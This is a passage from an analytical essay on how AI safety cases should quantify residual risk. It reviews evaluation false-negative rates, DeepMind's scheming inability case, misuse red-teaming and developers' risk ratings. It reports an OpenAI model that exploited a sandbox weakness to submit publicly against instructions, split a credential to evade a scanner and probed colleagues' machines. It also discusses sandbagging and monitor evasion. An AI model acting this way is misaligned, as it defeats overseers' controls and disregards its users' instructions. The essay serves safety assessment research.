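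| Prior confidence that the cars meet the goal | Fatality-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 69 million |
| 10% | 476 million |

The worst prior again has two points, one at the engineering goal and one just above the human fatality rate, where an unacceptable car is hardest to tell from an acceptable one. With 90% prior confidence, the evidence has to raise the odds from 9:1 to 19:1. With 10%, it has to raise them from 1:9 to 19:1, which takes almost seven times as many miles. Clean driving can't support a claim stricter than the engineering goal in either case.

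*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) reported that Waymo, a leading developer of self-driving cars, had driven over 20 million miles, less than a third of even the lower figure. The saving also depends on justifying the 90%. Zhao and colleagues would start from the share of similar systems, verified in similar ways, that proved free of safety faults after long use, and reduce it to allow for doubts about the data. Developers of frontier AI models have no comparable record.

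### What the logs must record

The details in an operating record can matter as much as its length. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a monitor that either allows a self-driving car's planned action or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by allowing a dangerous action. As long as the monitor never fails, a log that doesn't distinguish between these two types of failure supports the same conclusions as one that does.

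After a single failure, a log that doesn't record the kind of failure can be dangerously misleading. In one scenario, an assessor who knows only that a failure occurred needs roughly 10 billion more clean decisions to regain 95% confidence. An assessor who knows which kind it was, and applies the same caution to each kind separately, needs about 10 trillion. If the assessor can't rule out that a good monitor never makes that kind of mistake, no number of clean decisions is enough, because one such mistake would then be overwhelming evidence that the monitor is not good. An AI developer who logs every problem as an "incident", whether the model deleted a file or deceived a user, could regain confidence too early for the same reason.

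### Where the assumptions fail for AI models

The limit of 9 in a million assumes that uses are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give several reasons why software failures cluster. Inputs that cause failures often arrive in succession, and one failure can leave a system in a state that makes the next more likely. Uses of an AI model may also be correlated, since agents may work on one project for days and thousands of users may send variations of the same prompt. If failures cluster by day, the developer should count days instead of uses. A thousand uses without a failure over ten days then count as ten trials, and the limit is about 0.09% per day.

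Salako and Zhao find that when an assessor doubts that outcomes are independent, continued use without failures can eventually lower confidence that the system is reliable, unless the assessor was confident enough beforehand. A long run without failures may mean only that conditions have been easy, and harder conditions could follow.

Changes in use also weaken the record. If no kind of use becomes more than ten times as common, the limit rises at most tenfold, to 86 in a million. But there is no such limit for a new kind of use, such as sending email or spending money when the model couldn't before. Salako and Muhammad therefore apply their results only between significant software updates or changes of environment.

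Even an update that makes a model safer requires a new risk calculation. Suppose an update cuts the failure rate of an unsafe model from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. After 1,000 clean uses of the updated model, the chance that the next use fails is 8.5 in a million. An assessor who kept the old failure rate in the prior would report only 0.01 in a million, because 1,000 clean uses are much stronger evidence against frequent failures than against rare ones.

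Developers also miss failures. If they notice only one in ten, the limit is ten times as high, again 86 in a million. Some failures, such as a security hole in code a model wrote, take months to surface, so recent uses should not count as clean yet. When a safeguard blocks an action, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. Salako and Muhammad note that a safe outcome after a car brakes does not prove that it needed to brake. Likewise, an AI developer has to judge whether blocked actions would have caused harm, and can't count them all as successes.

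Misbehaviour that depends on a rare condition is the hardest to rule out. Suppose an unsafe model fails only in a situation that arises once in a million uses. It has a 99.9% chance of completing 1,000 uses without failing, so a clean record leaves the residual risk at 2.3%. The limit on the risk from the next use still holds if the situation arises at random, but not if it can suddenly become common, for example when a certain date arrives or an attacker publishes a prompt that triggers the misbehaviour. A model that misbehaves only when its inputs suggest nobody is monitoring it could also build up a long clean record under monitoring.

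### OpenAI's long-running model

If "safe" means that a model never fails, a single failure proves the model unsafe. Strigini and Povyakalo consider this an advantage of the method because it matches engineering practice. When a critical product fails, engineers either withdraw and fix it, or show that the failure had another cause or that the fault is acceptably rare. A fixed product counts as a new product and needs a new prior. If safe models are instead allowed a failure rate of one in 100,000, one failure in 1,000 uses no longer proves the model unsafe, but it still raises the worst-case probability that the model is unsafe from 2.3% to about 47%.

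In July 2026, OpenAI described several failures that its evaluations had not captured in a long-running model. In one, the model was working on a public competition to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was told to post results only to the company's Slack, but the competition's instructions asked for a submission on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox meant to block outside access, then submitted its results publicly. Earlier models had given up on that step. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other competitors had already seen and used the method.

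In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked it after detecting an access credential, so the model split the credential into two pieces and reassembled them when the program ran. It wrote openly that it was doing this to get around the scanner.

After pausing access, OpenAI built new evaluations from the failures and trained the model to remember its instructions over long tasks. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session, and gave users better ways to inspect the model's work. OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. The missed behaviour included exploring other machines without good reason and trying, unsuccessfully,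 to reach some that belonged to other employees.

OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards over the next several weeks. This is encouraging, but nobody can use it to set an upper limit on the failure rate without knowing the number and kinds of uses. OpenAI also kept adjusting the safeguards to reduce needless interruptions. Each adjustment changed the system, so the earlier clean record still applies only if the safeguards remained at least as effective against the same failures.

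Under the broader definition of "unsafe", which covers long tasks, the model was a false pass, so β for this kind of model was above zero. OpenAI's explanation is that tests designed for shorter tasks can miss what a persistent model does, and it says evaluations should match real use in length as well as content. This was a systematic failure, so running the old tests more often would probably not have helped. The new evaluations should catch similar behaviour, but catching the failures that inspired them does not measure β for failures nobody has seen yet.

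### False passes without a denominator

Estimating β requires a count of all the unsafe models tested, however many false passes are known. Suppose a developer has found two false passes among its released models. If its evaluation also caught two unsafe models, β was 50%. If it caught 38, β was 5%. If it caught 38 but ten more unsafe models passed and nobody has noticed yet, β was 24%.

Developers could count the models that failed, but they would have to investigate each one to tell unsafe models from false alarms. They can't count the false passes that nobody has discovered. Public reports are also biased, because a false pass that causes an incident attracts attention, while the public may never hear about an unsafe model that failed its evaluation. Estimating β from these reports would make it look high even if the evaluations caught nearly every unsafe model.

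Developers can still use known false passes to test a claim about residual risk, because residual risk is the share of passing models that are unsafe, and developers know how many models passed. If two of 20 passing models turned out to be unsafe, the share of false passes was at least 10%. If each model's true residual risk were 2.3% and the results were independent, two or more false passes would occur about 8% of the time, which is a reason to doubt the 2.3% figure but not enough to reject it. A single false pass would not be surprising, since at least one would occur about 37% of the time.

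## What do published safety cases say about residual risk?

Outsiders can check a claimed residual risk of 2.3% against later false passes only if the developer publishes the claim. They also need the definition of "unsafe", the false-negative rate β and the prior π to recalculate the figure, and a limit on acceptable risk to judge it.

The table below applies these questions to three documents. The first is a 2025 safety case in which Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming. The second is the example safety case by Clymer and colleagues, in which a hypothetical developer argues that safeguards keep the risk of misuse low. The third is the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI published in May 2026 to explain how its practices meet new AI laws in California and the European Union. It sets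 out how the company decides whether to accept residual risk, but it is not a safety case for a particular model.

| | DeepMind's scheming case | Clymer and colleagues | OpenAI's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is "unsafe" defined? | Partly, since "severe harm" has no definition | Yes, as expected harm above a threshold T | Yes, by the size of the harm and by tiers of capability |
| Is β given? | No | No, but the red team's results should be conservative | No, but test results count only as a lower bound on capability |
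| Is a prior given? | No | No, but the developer estimates the risk without the AI system | No |
| Is a probability stated? | In words, "almost certainly incapable" | The method produces an expected harm | No |
| Is there a limit? | No | Yes, T | Yes, the tiers, but no maximum probability |

None of the three gives both inputs for calculating ρ.

### DeepMind's scheming inability case

Phuong and colleagues first argue that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, meaning some knowledge of what it is and where it is running. They then argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these, based on five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. In one stealth test, the model had to tamper with the traces of its own actions. In another, it had to word prohibited content so that a monitor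 would not detect it. A low score counts as a pass, because the developer wants to show that the model can't do these things.

DeepMind's argument is meant to hold even if the model is misaligned, so DeepMind doesn't have to estimate how likely misalignment is. This helps because nobody has good data for that estimate. But the calculation still needs a prior probability that the model has the dangerous abilities.

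Six outsiders reviewed the case in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026). They spent about four person-months on the review and had little contact with DeepMind. They judged the case by the standards for a deployment decision, though they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it for one or meant it only as research. They praised the case as unusually explicit about its argument and some of its weaknesses, and attributed its gaps to the state of the field.

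Some of those gaps are in the definitions. DeepMind had written elsewhere that society, not the company, should decide which harms are severe. The reviewers reply that a developer must choose a definition until society agrees on one. They used their own, a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in losses, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties. They also couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant use within DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. And the main claim is that the model "could not" cause severe harm, which is stronger than the abstract's "almost certainly incapable". Taken literally, "could not" means zero residual risk, while "almost certainly" could leave a risk of 1% or one in a million.

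### Does severe harm take both abilities?

The residual risk depends heavily on DeepMind's first claim. Suppose the tests leave a 10% chance that the model has enough stealth and a 10% chance that it has enough situational awareness, and that these are independent. If severe harm takes both abilities, the chance that the model is dangerous is 1%. If either ability is enough, it is 19%. (All these figures are hypothetical.)

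The reviewers argue that either stealth or situational awareness alone could be enough. A stealthy model without situational awareness might find the information it needs in its prompt. A model with awareness but no stealth might persuade staff to relax their oversight, or act openly with their approval. If there is a 10% chance that one ability is enough, the overall risk is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 19%, or 2.8%, nearly three times the original 1%.

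DeepMind argues that severe harm requires exceptional stealth because ordinary oversight has usually stopped human employees from sabotaging their companies. The reviewers offer two counterexamples. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused an estimated $2 billion or more in losses in the United Kingdom alone. In 2012 faulty software released by the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

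At both Knight Capital and CrowdStrike, ordinary controls let a harmful change through, so nobody needed stealth. Only CrowdStrike is a clear example of severe harm, because Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold. Still, the incidents show that one bad change can do enormous damage, which refutes the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. Because both were accidents, they are weaker evidence of how often a model that intended harm would get such a change approved.

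Independence is doubtful too, because a model that deliberately underperformed could hide both abilities at once. If every model with one ability also had the other, the chance of having both would be 10% instead of 1%. The reviewers note that DeepMind acknowledged that the model might sandbag, but took no measures against it and did not test how much sandbagging would affect the conclusion. In their view, the case therefore assumes the inability it is supposed to demonstrate, because a model with even modest strategic awareness could do badly on purpose. This objection is strongest for models well above the danger threshold, because a model just above it would have to recognise nearly every test and fail each one convincingly.

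### Sixteen tests, but fewer pieces of evidence

In nine of the eleven awareness tests, the model has to realise that it can't finish its task without changing a configuration file. The reviewers therefore count about three distinct tests instead of eleven. Suppose each distinct test has an independent 50% chance of missing a model with dangerous awareness. Eleven such tests would all miss it about one time in 2,000, while three would all miss it one time in eight.

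According to the reviewers, only two of the five stealth tests, on covering tracks and evading a monitor, meaningfully support DeepMind's claim. A model might fail a third, on breaking rules over a long task, just because it plans poorly. The reviewers consider the other two weak evidence against the claim. One of these tests whether a model can push people towards bad decisions. Models succeeded undetected 35% to 56% of the time, but the reviewers think this test measures persuasion more than stealth.

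DeepMind's safety case grades its evidence in words, on a scale from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. The stealth results give moderate confirmation that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tests. They give only weak confirmation that it lacks the stealth that would matter in real use, where it might have better tools, a memory and different monitors. The grades for situational awareness are the same, moderate for the claim about the tests and weak for the claim about real use.

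DeepMind listed many of these doubts itself. It noted, for example, that its human baselines were few and noisy, that AI agents may act too fast for human oversight, and that economic pressure may weaken that oversight. It still expected the safety case to hold in the near future. The reviewers infer that DeepMind considered the remaining risks acceptable, but they found neither an estimate of those risks nor an explanation of why DeepMind accepted them.

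They also argue that systems capable of severe harm typically need failure probabilities of around one in a billion, and that black-box testing alone cannot demonstrate this. They are probably right, since even a small doubt about the analysis keeps the upper limit on risk that can be guaranteed far above that level. But that standard comes from other industries, and almost no safety case based on evaluations could meet it. A case for a limit of 1% could still be useful if it included the figures needed to check it.

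### Why the reviewers gave no likelihood ratios

The reviewers had a framework for giving such figures. For each claim, they asked whether the evidence was more to be expected if the claim was true than if it was false, which is the comparison that a likelihood ratio measures. But they decided against reporting point estimates in the body of their paper, for three reasons:

- The probabilities they would have had to assign were highly subjective.
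- The pieces of evidence overlapped and were not independent.
- The main disputes were about whether the tests measured the right abilities and whether the results would carry over to real use, and more precise arithmetic would not settle them.

Two members of the team weighed the evidence in this way. They found that doing so forced them to examine it from several angles, but that the outputs were not directly useful.

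The first reason applies equally to verbal grades, since "weak confirmation" is also a subjective judgement. Grouping similar tests, as the reviewers did with the nine configuration tests, partly addresses the second reason. The third is the most persuasive, because a likelihood ratio calculated from test scores alone could describe test performance precisely and still be badly wrong about danger in use.

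A range can express that doubt. Suppose that the tests have a β of 20% if they measure the right ability, and that otherwise a dangerous model passes as often as a safe one, 95% of the time. With a prior of 10%:

| Probability that the tests measure the right ability | β | Residual risk after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 27.5% | 3.1% |
| 30% | 72.5% | 7.8% |

The reviewers recommend that developers include in each safety case a quantitative summary of the remaining risk and a target to compare it with. With numbers, readers who disagree about how far to trust the tests could see how much their disagreement changes the risk estimate, which is hard to do with ratings like "moderate" and "weak".

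### Turning red-team results into a risk estimate

Clymer and colleagues show how a developer could produce such a number for misuse. Their hypothetical developer knows from capability evaluations that its assistant could help someone cause large-scale harm, so it can't argue that the model is incapable. The developer has to show that safeguards, such as refusals, monitoring and account bans, keep expected harm below the threshold T. T might be a number of deaths per year or an amount of financial damage, so it limits expected harm rather than the residual risk ρ.

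The developer first measures how long it takes to get past the safeguards. Experts in the threat write a representative set of harmful requests, and each member of a red team tries to get the assistant to fulfil them. The developer grades each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the assistant would give without safeguards. This produces a curve for each red teamer that relates the time spent evading safeguards to the number of requests fulfilled.

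When a red team member would have been banned, the developer adds time to the member's score instead, because real bans would interrupt the work and make the results erratic. A second red team estimates how much time to add by trying to get around the identity checks for opening new accounts. The developer then combines the curves and extrapolates them into a single trend.

The *uplift model* converts this trend into a risk. It needs two further inputs, both about novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. One is how likely an attempt is to succeed after a given amount of time. The other is how much time novices are willing to spend. As Clymer and colleagues describe it, the developer:

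1. estimates the risk if it does not release the assistant;
2. estimates the risk if it releases the assistant without safeguards, then adjusts this for the time that evading the safeguards takes;
3. subtracts the first risk from the adjusted second one.

In an invented example of the calculation, ten novices a year attempt an attack. Eight give up after a month and two continue for six months. The safeguards take three months to evade, so they stop the eight completely and leave the two with three months of useful help.

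| | Chance of success after one month | After six months | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0% | 0.1% | 0.002 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 0.5% | 5% | 0.14 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 0% | 2% | 0.04 |

Releasing the assistant with safeguards adds 0.038 expected successes per year, or about one every 26 years. If T is 0.05 per year, the developer can release it.

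This figure holds only if the red team did not overlook a quick way past the safeguards. If it did, the safeguards add no delay and the increase is 0.138 per year. With a 10% chance of such an oversight, the average increase is 0.048, just under the threshold. With a 15% chance, it is 0.053, which is over the threshold, so the developer should not release. The chance of an oversight plays the same role here as the systematic part of β in a capability evaluation, and it can't be estimated from the red team's own results.

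Clymer and colleagues deal with uncertainty mainly by requiring each estimate to be conservative. Red teamers should on average be more competent than novice attackers, have comparable resources and be well paid for success. The harmful requests should represent what attackers would ask, and the assistant should behave in the evaluation as it does in use. The uplift model should also give an upper bound on the risk over the next month if the safeguards suddenly stopped working. They assume the developer would need a month to respond, though they call that period an arbitrary stand-in. Some of the uplift model's inputs come from expert surveys.

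If all these assumptions hold, the result is an upper bound on the expected harm. But the safety case doesn't include a probability that they all hold, and each layer of caution makes the final figure harder to interpret and risks "crying wolf". Even a competent red team may miss methods that attackers find, because attackers may far outnumber it. If each person has a 1% chance of discovering a particular quick method, there is an 82% chance that all 20 members of a red team miss it, but at least one of 1,000 attackers will almost certainly find it. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the red team keep working after release and follow social media, black markets and new attack methods, as real attackers would.

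### OpenAI's risk tiers

OpenAI's framework covers risks that a model will materially contribute to severe harm, defined as more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of damage or losses, in a single incident. It sets three tiers of increasing capability for three of the four types of risk. A model reaches the second tier for cyberattacks, for example, if it removes bottlenecks for small organisations by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. The fourth type is harmful manipulation, such as election interference, where OpenAI calls its approach exploratory.

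OpenAI says it estimates the probability and severity of harm from cyberattacks, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and from loss of control. But the framework sets no maximum probability, and OpenAI decides whether to accept the residual risk by reviewing the tiers and adding a safety margin. For example, it says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it had no direct evidence that they had crossed it but could not rule it out.

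This rightly puts the burden of proof on the developer, since one that knows little about β can't rule out much and so needs stricter safeguards. Treating elicited performance as a lower bound on capability, as OpenAI also does, has the same effect. But the framework gives no standard for "rule out", so it's unclear whether the 2.3% probability that the model is unsafe after a pass in the running example would be low enough. OpenAI relies on a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", so two careful assessors with the same results could reach opposite decisions.

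A model reaches the second of OpenAI's loss-of-control tiers partly by showing that it can reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods. A model with that ability could also hide it, so β may be highest for the models that belong in the tier. The reviewers of DeepMind's case similarly note that stealth tests stop working once a model is stealthy enough to defeat them. OpenAI describes most of its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory.

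The framework also serves as OpenAI's public summary under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Signatories must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, either in numbers or in words such as "moderate". They must also leave a safety margin for uncertainty, including the chance that evaluations failed to bring out everything a model can do. A company can meet these requirements without publishing a prior or a false-negative rate.

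### "Very low" and "low"

Anthropic rated the risk from Claude Opus 5 as "very low" in July 2026, and the risk from its successor, Claude Opus 5.5, as "low" in September. Readers can infer that Anthropic thought the risk had risen, but to know by how much, they need the range of probabilities behind each word. The risk rose tenfold if "very low" means about 0.1% and "low" means about 1%, but only doubled if they mean 1% and 2%.

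In Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on sabotage risk, "very low" described the risk that a model's misaligned actions would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe, not the probability that the model is misaligned. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being misaligned, and a misaligned model has a 1% chance of contributing to a catastrophe despite the company's safeguards. The risk of catastrophe is then 0.1%. If weaker safeguards raised the 1% to 10%, this risk would rise to 1%, even with the same model and evaluation results. A move from "very low" to "low" could reflect a more dangerous model, weaker evidence about it, or a change in how people use it.

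Outside review can make a verbal rating more credible. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's pilot report in October 2025 and its sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues call these reviews the closest work to their own, and say one difference is that they themselves had limited contact with the developer. A reviewer with more access can check whether the evidence supports the rating, but the reviewer and the developer may agree on "very low" and still have different probabilities in mind.

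### Safety cases for training

Most AI safety cases concern the decision to release a model. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally, the documentation would be a full safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". The company acknowledges that it will be hard to match the rigour of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power, because unexpected behaviour emerges at each new level of capability.

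This partly answers Feakins and colleagues, who object that AI developers justify a model only after building it. They argue that a safety case should rest on risk management throughout development, including a decision about how much risk is acceptable. Otherwise it can become what safety engineers call "paper safety", a document that only confirms a decision already made.

The proposed guidelines cover several quantities that affect residual risk. According to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, OpenAI recommends that developers track how often models recognise tests and set levels at which training must stop. It also recommends live monitoring with high recall (sensitivity, or 1 − β), meaning that the monitor should catch most misaligned actions. A monitor with 99% recall could still miss every bad action by a model that misbehaves in a way the monitor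 wasn't built to detect.

*OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, an article on the Chinese news site IT之家, reports that under OpenAI's proposal several senior leaders would review each safety case, and any one could veto the training run. The leaders responsible for the run would also be accountable for the safety case and any incidents, including in their performance reviews. As with repeated tests, adding reviewers who can veto a run does little to reduce residual risk if they all rely on the same misleading evaluation.

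By November, OpenAI had gone further. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company wrote that it had introduced safety cases as a process. It said a model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before external release. At each stage, OpenAI assesses whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's launch safety reports, argued after leaving that the company rushes from one launch to the next, according to Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*. He also warned that the latest models may recognise alignment tests and behave quite differently in real use, in which case the review at each stage could rely on the same false pass.

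## How should a safety case state the residual risk?

DeepMind's reviewers want each safety case to include a quantitative summary of the remaining risk. To write one, a developer has to distinguish the probability that the model is unsafe, which belongs in the claim, from how confident a reader should be in the argument for that claim.

### The claim and the argument behind it

Barrett and colleagues explain the difference with a weather forecast. If a forecaster predicts sun, and past predictions of sun were wrong one time in 20, the forecaster can be 95% confident in the prediction. The 95% describes how reliable the forecasting is, and readers would still need it if the prediction were itself a probability, such as a 70% chance of sun.

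In the running example, suppose the evaluation has caught all ten planted-flaw models and the developer is 95% sure that β is at most 26%. A β of 26% gives a residual risk of 3.0%, so the developer could claim that this model has at most a 3% chance of being unsafe. It should be only about 95% confident in that claim, because the bound on β may be wrong. Writing "we are 95% confident that the model is safe" would confuse the two figures. Readers could take it to mean a 5% chance that the model is unsafe, which the developer never calculated.

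The developer can combine the two figures with a formula that Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, use for this purpose. With P for the probability that the argument is correct:

overall risk = P × (risk if the argument is correct) + (1 − P) × (risk if it is not)

Ord and colleagues' formula for scientific reports has the same form. In the running example, with P updated for the pass, it gives at most 3.4%, the same limit as the conservative rule. A developer that reports 3.4% should say that this figure already includes the doubt about β. Otherwise a cautious reader may count that doubt twice by adding a margin for it.

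Bloomfield and Rushby call a probability stated in the claim *internal* and confidence in the argument *external*. Some nuclear safety cases use an internal probability, such as the chance that a protection system fails when it is needed, and every step of the argument must support that number. Other safety cases claim that a system is correct without giving a probability, and assessors separately judge how confident to be in that claim.

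Barrett and colleagues describe a trade-off between how strong a claim is and how much confidence it deserves. A developer can claim that its model poses no cyber risk, but few readers should have much confidence in so strong a claim. A weaker claim, that the probability of losses above some amount is at most some percentage, may deserve more. Barrett and colleagues report that Bloomfield and Rushby prefer an internal probability, one stated in the claim itself, when the goal is a probabilistic statement about the system, as it is with residual risk. General rules for scoring arguments don't reflect how a particular system works. A number in the claim gives the developer a reason to change the argument, or the system, until the evidence supports it.

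Makers of cars and aircraft can also argue that they followed an industry standard that specifies how much assurance work each level of risk requires. Barrett and colleagues found no such standard for frontier AI.

### How doubts add up

Most safety cases need several things to be true at once. Suppose a conclusion holds if all n components of an argument hold, and an assessor gives them probabilities p₁ to pₙ. If the components are independent, the probability that all of them hold is:

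confidence = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

This is the *product rule*. Without independence, the assessor can still set a lower limit. The argument fails only if at least one component fails, and the chance of that can't exceed the sum of the separate chances of failure. Therefore:

confidence ≥ 1 − [(1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂) + … + (1 − pₙ)]

This is the *sum-of-doubts rule*. It is exact when no two components can fail together. (Barrett and colleagues say it is exact when the doubts are independent, but this error does not affect the limit.) With seven components at 95% each, the product rule gives 70% and the sum-of-doubts rule gives at least 65%.

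Barrett and colleagues applied both rules to a fragment of a hypothetical safety case about cyberattacks. The fragment's conclusion is that, if a new kind of AI-enabled attack appears, the developer will detect it and take the model offline within seven days. To do this, the developer must detect the attack within one day, revise the safety case within the next five, and switch the model off within one more. Each of these three steps depends on evidence and on an assumption that the evidence applies, which makes six components. The seventh is that the steps follow one another without delay.

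Barrett and colleagues gave the components illustrative probabilities of 60% to 90%, which yielded 17% confidence in the conclusion under the product rule. The doubts added up to 150%, so the sum-of-doubts rule could not guarantee any confidence. They then asked what 95% confidence in the conclusion would require. If all seven components are equally certain, each needs a probability of about 99.3% under either rule. With 50 components, each needs 99.9%.

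Barrett and colleagues think such levels would be extremely hard to reach, because many components are judgements about future events. They note that even 95% may be far too low for the most serious harms, and that a complete safety case would have many more components than this fragment.

A low score does not always mean a weak argument. Under both rules, adding a component with any doubt lowers the total, so a developer that states its assumptions scores worse than one that does not. Assessors can raise scores to reward thoroughness, but Barrett and colleagues object that such adjustments are ad hoc and hard to reproduce. Their components are also unlikely to be independent. The same team and budget might support detection, revision and shutdown, so a shortage of money could make all three fail.

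In 2025 Bloomfield and Rushby, who had proposed both rules for this purpose, stopped recommending them for general use because they had concluded that the rules gave very low confidence for almost any large argument and barely reflected how its parts fit together. They still consider the product rule exact for the seven-day fragment, where each step starts from the success of the one before. If the probability of a timely revision already assumes that somebody detected the attack, multiplying the probabilities is correct even though the steps depend on one another.

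### When a second argument helps

Doubts accumulate when a conclusion needs every part of an argument. They shrink when several lines of argument each support the whole conclusion and would fail for different reasons. Bloomfield and Rushby give an example with three parts, in which an assessor has 90%, 85% and 80% confidence:

| How the parts relate | Confidence in the conclusion |
|---|---|
| The conclusion needs all three, and they may be dependent | At least 55% |
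| The conclusion needs all three, and they are independent | 61% |
| Each supports the whole conclusion, but the weaker ones add nothing new | 90% |
| Each supports the whole conclusion, and their doubts are independent | 99.7% |

The same three numbers can therefore justify anything from 55% to 99.7%. If a developer publishes only a combined figure, readers cannot tell which row it used.

If two lines are independent, their doubts multiply, so doubts of 5% and 10% leave a combined doubt of 0.5%. But the developer has to justify the independence. Bloomfield and Rushby consider an assessor who is only 90% confident that two such lines are diverse and independent enough. They multiply the combined confidence of 99.5% by 90% and get about 89.5%, which is less than the 95% from the better line alone. This result is reasonable if the assessor doubts that either line is relevant to the conclusion.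 If the only doubt is about independence, the result is too low, because the better line would still support the conclusion with 95% confidence.

Two lines of evidence can be wrong for the same reason, as when two evaluations were validated on the same planted-flaw models. If the developer can't show how much the doubts about each line overlap, it should claim no more confidence than the stronger one gives alone.

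### A statement for the running example

Suppose the running example concerns a programming assistant that might sabotage its users' work. With invented details, a developer could write:

> "The probability that Assistant 3.1 is unsafe is at most 3.4%. We call it unsafe if it would sabotage at least 1% of the programming tasks it receives. This claim covers version 3.1, with a code editor and no internet access, when our own staff use it for programming. The model passed our sabotage evaluation, which caught all ten planted-flaw models we tried. We had trained those models from one base model to sabotage code. We are at least 95% sure that the evaluation misses no more than 26% of unsafe models. It wrongly failed one of 20 safe models, and we assume a false-positive rate of 5%. Before testing, we put the probability that the model was unsafe at 10%, the average from a panel of safety staff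 and outside experts whose answers ran from 3% to 30%. Across those priors, our upper bound on the residual risk runs from 0.96% to 11.8%. Our board set a limit of 1% before the evaluation. Our bound of 3.4% exceeds that limit, so we are not releasing the model. At a prior of 10%, meeting the limit would require a false-negative rate of at most 8.6%. We have not shown that flaws arising in training are as easy to catch as planted ones. If there is only an 80% chance that they are, the residual risk could be as high as 4.9%. This claim lapses if anyone updates or retrains the model, gives it new tools or a new kind of task, or confirms a case of sabotage. It also lapses if our evaluation misses a planted-flaw model."

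By contrast, "the model passed all evaluations" gives a result but no conclusion about risk, and it can be true whether the evaluations are excellent or useless. With a prior of 10%, the residual risk after a pass is 0.58% if the false-negative rate β is 5%, and 10% if β is 95%. Readers also can't tell from the statement how many earlier versions failed.

"Risk is low" is a conclusion, but like Anthropic's verbal ratings, it gives readers no figure to check. A developer could honestly describe a 3.4% risk this way, even though that is more than three times the developer's own limit.

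### What a complete statement needs

Each part of the statement gives readers something they need to check or use the claim:

| What to include | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| Definition of "unsafe" | π, β and α have no values without it |
| Exact model, tools and use | A new version or tool can make the test results irrelevant |
| β, with its range, the sample size and the kind of test model | Ten catches out of ten and 59 out of 59 are both perfect records, but they bound β at 26% and 5% |
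| α | One false alarm in 20 is compatible with an α of 25%, which would raise the 3.4% to 4.2% |
| Prior and its source | Readers who disagree with the prior can substitute their own |
| Resulting range for ρ | Readers can see whether the disputed inputs would change the decision |
| Limit on ρ | Nobody can otherwise tell whether 3.4% is acceptable |
| Open defeaters | An unresolved doubt may matter more than anything the developer measured |
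| Events that void the claim | The figures describe one model in one setting |

The exact version matters because a model can change without any action by the people who rely on the safety case. Lee and colleagues point out that many companies build products on models that another company maintains and may update without notice. These companies can't freeze the configuration that assessors checked, so they should record its version and treat the claim as expired after any update, at least until somebody has compared the new version with the old.

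Feakins and colleagues describe a safety case as covering a given application in a given operating environment, with the developer maintaining it until the system goes out of service. A list of events that void the safety case helps the developer maintain it, because staff know in advance when they have to reopen it. Without a list, they may argue after each change that the change was too small to matter.

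An open *defeater* is an unresolved doubt that would undermine a step of the safety case if it proved correct. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) accept that some doubts will remain, but want developers to consciously accept each one and record the decision. Their later report sorts these doubts by the risk they pose. A developer may accept a minor doubt, though many minor doubts can add up to an unacceptable risk. The developer has to resolve or mitigate any single doubt whose risk exceeds the threshold for concern.

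By that standard, the model statement leaves too much doubt about whether the planted flaws resemble real ones. That doubt could add 1.5 percentage points to the residual risk, which is more than the 1% limit. Even if the rest of its argument were perfect, the developer would need evidence of the resemblance.

Barrett and colleagues suggest adding a category for doubts about conditions outside the developer's control. The model statement avoids many of these doubts because it covers only use by the developer's own staff. If the public could use the assistant, the developer would also have to list doubts about what attackers might do with it.

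The wording can also influence readers. Barrett and colleagues cite medical research in which patients were more willing to take a drug when told that 90% of people had no side effects than when told that 10% had side effects. They recommend stating the chance of the bad outcome, so the developer should write that the model has up to a 3.4% chance of being unsafe, rather than calling it "at least 96.6% safe".

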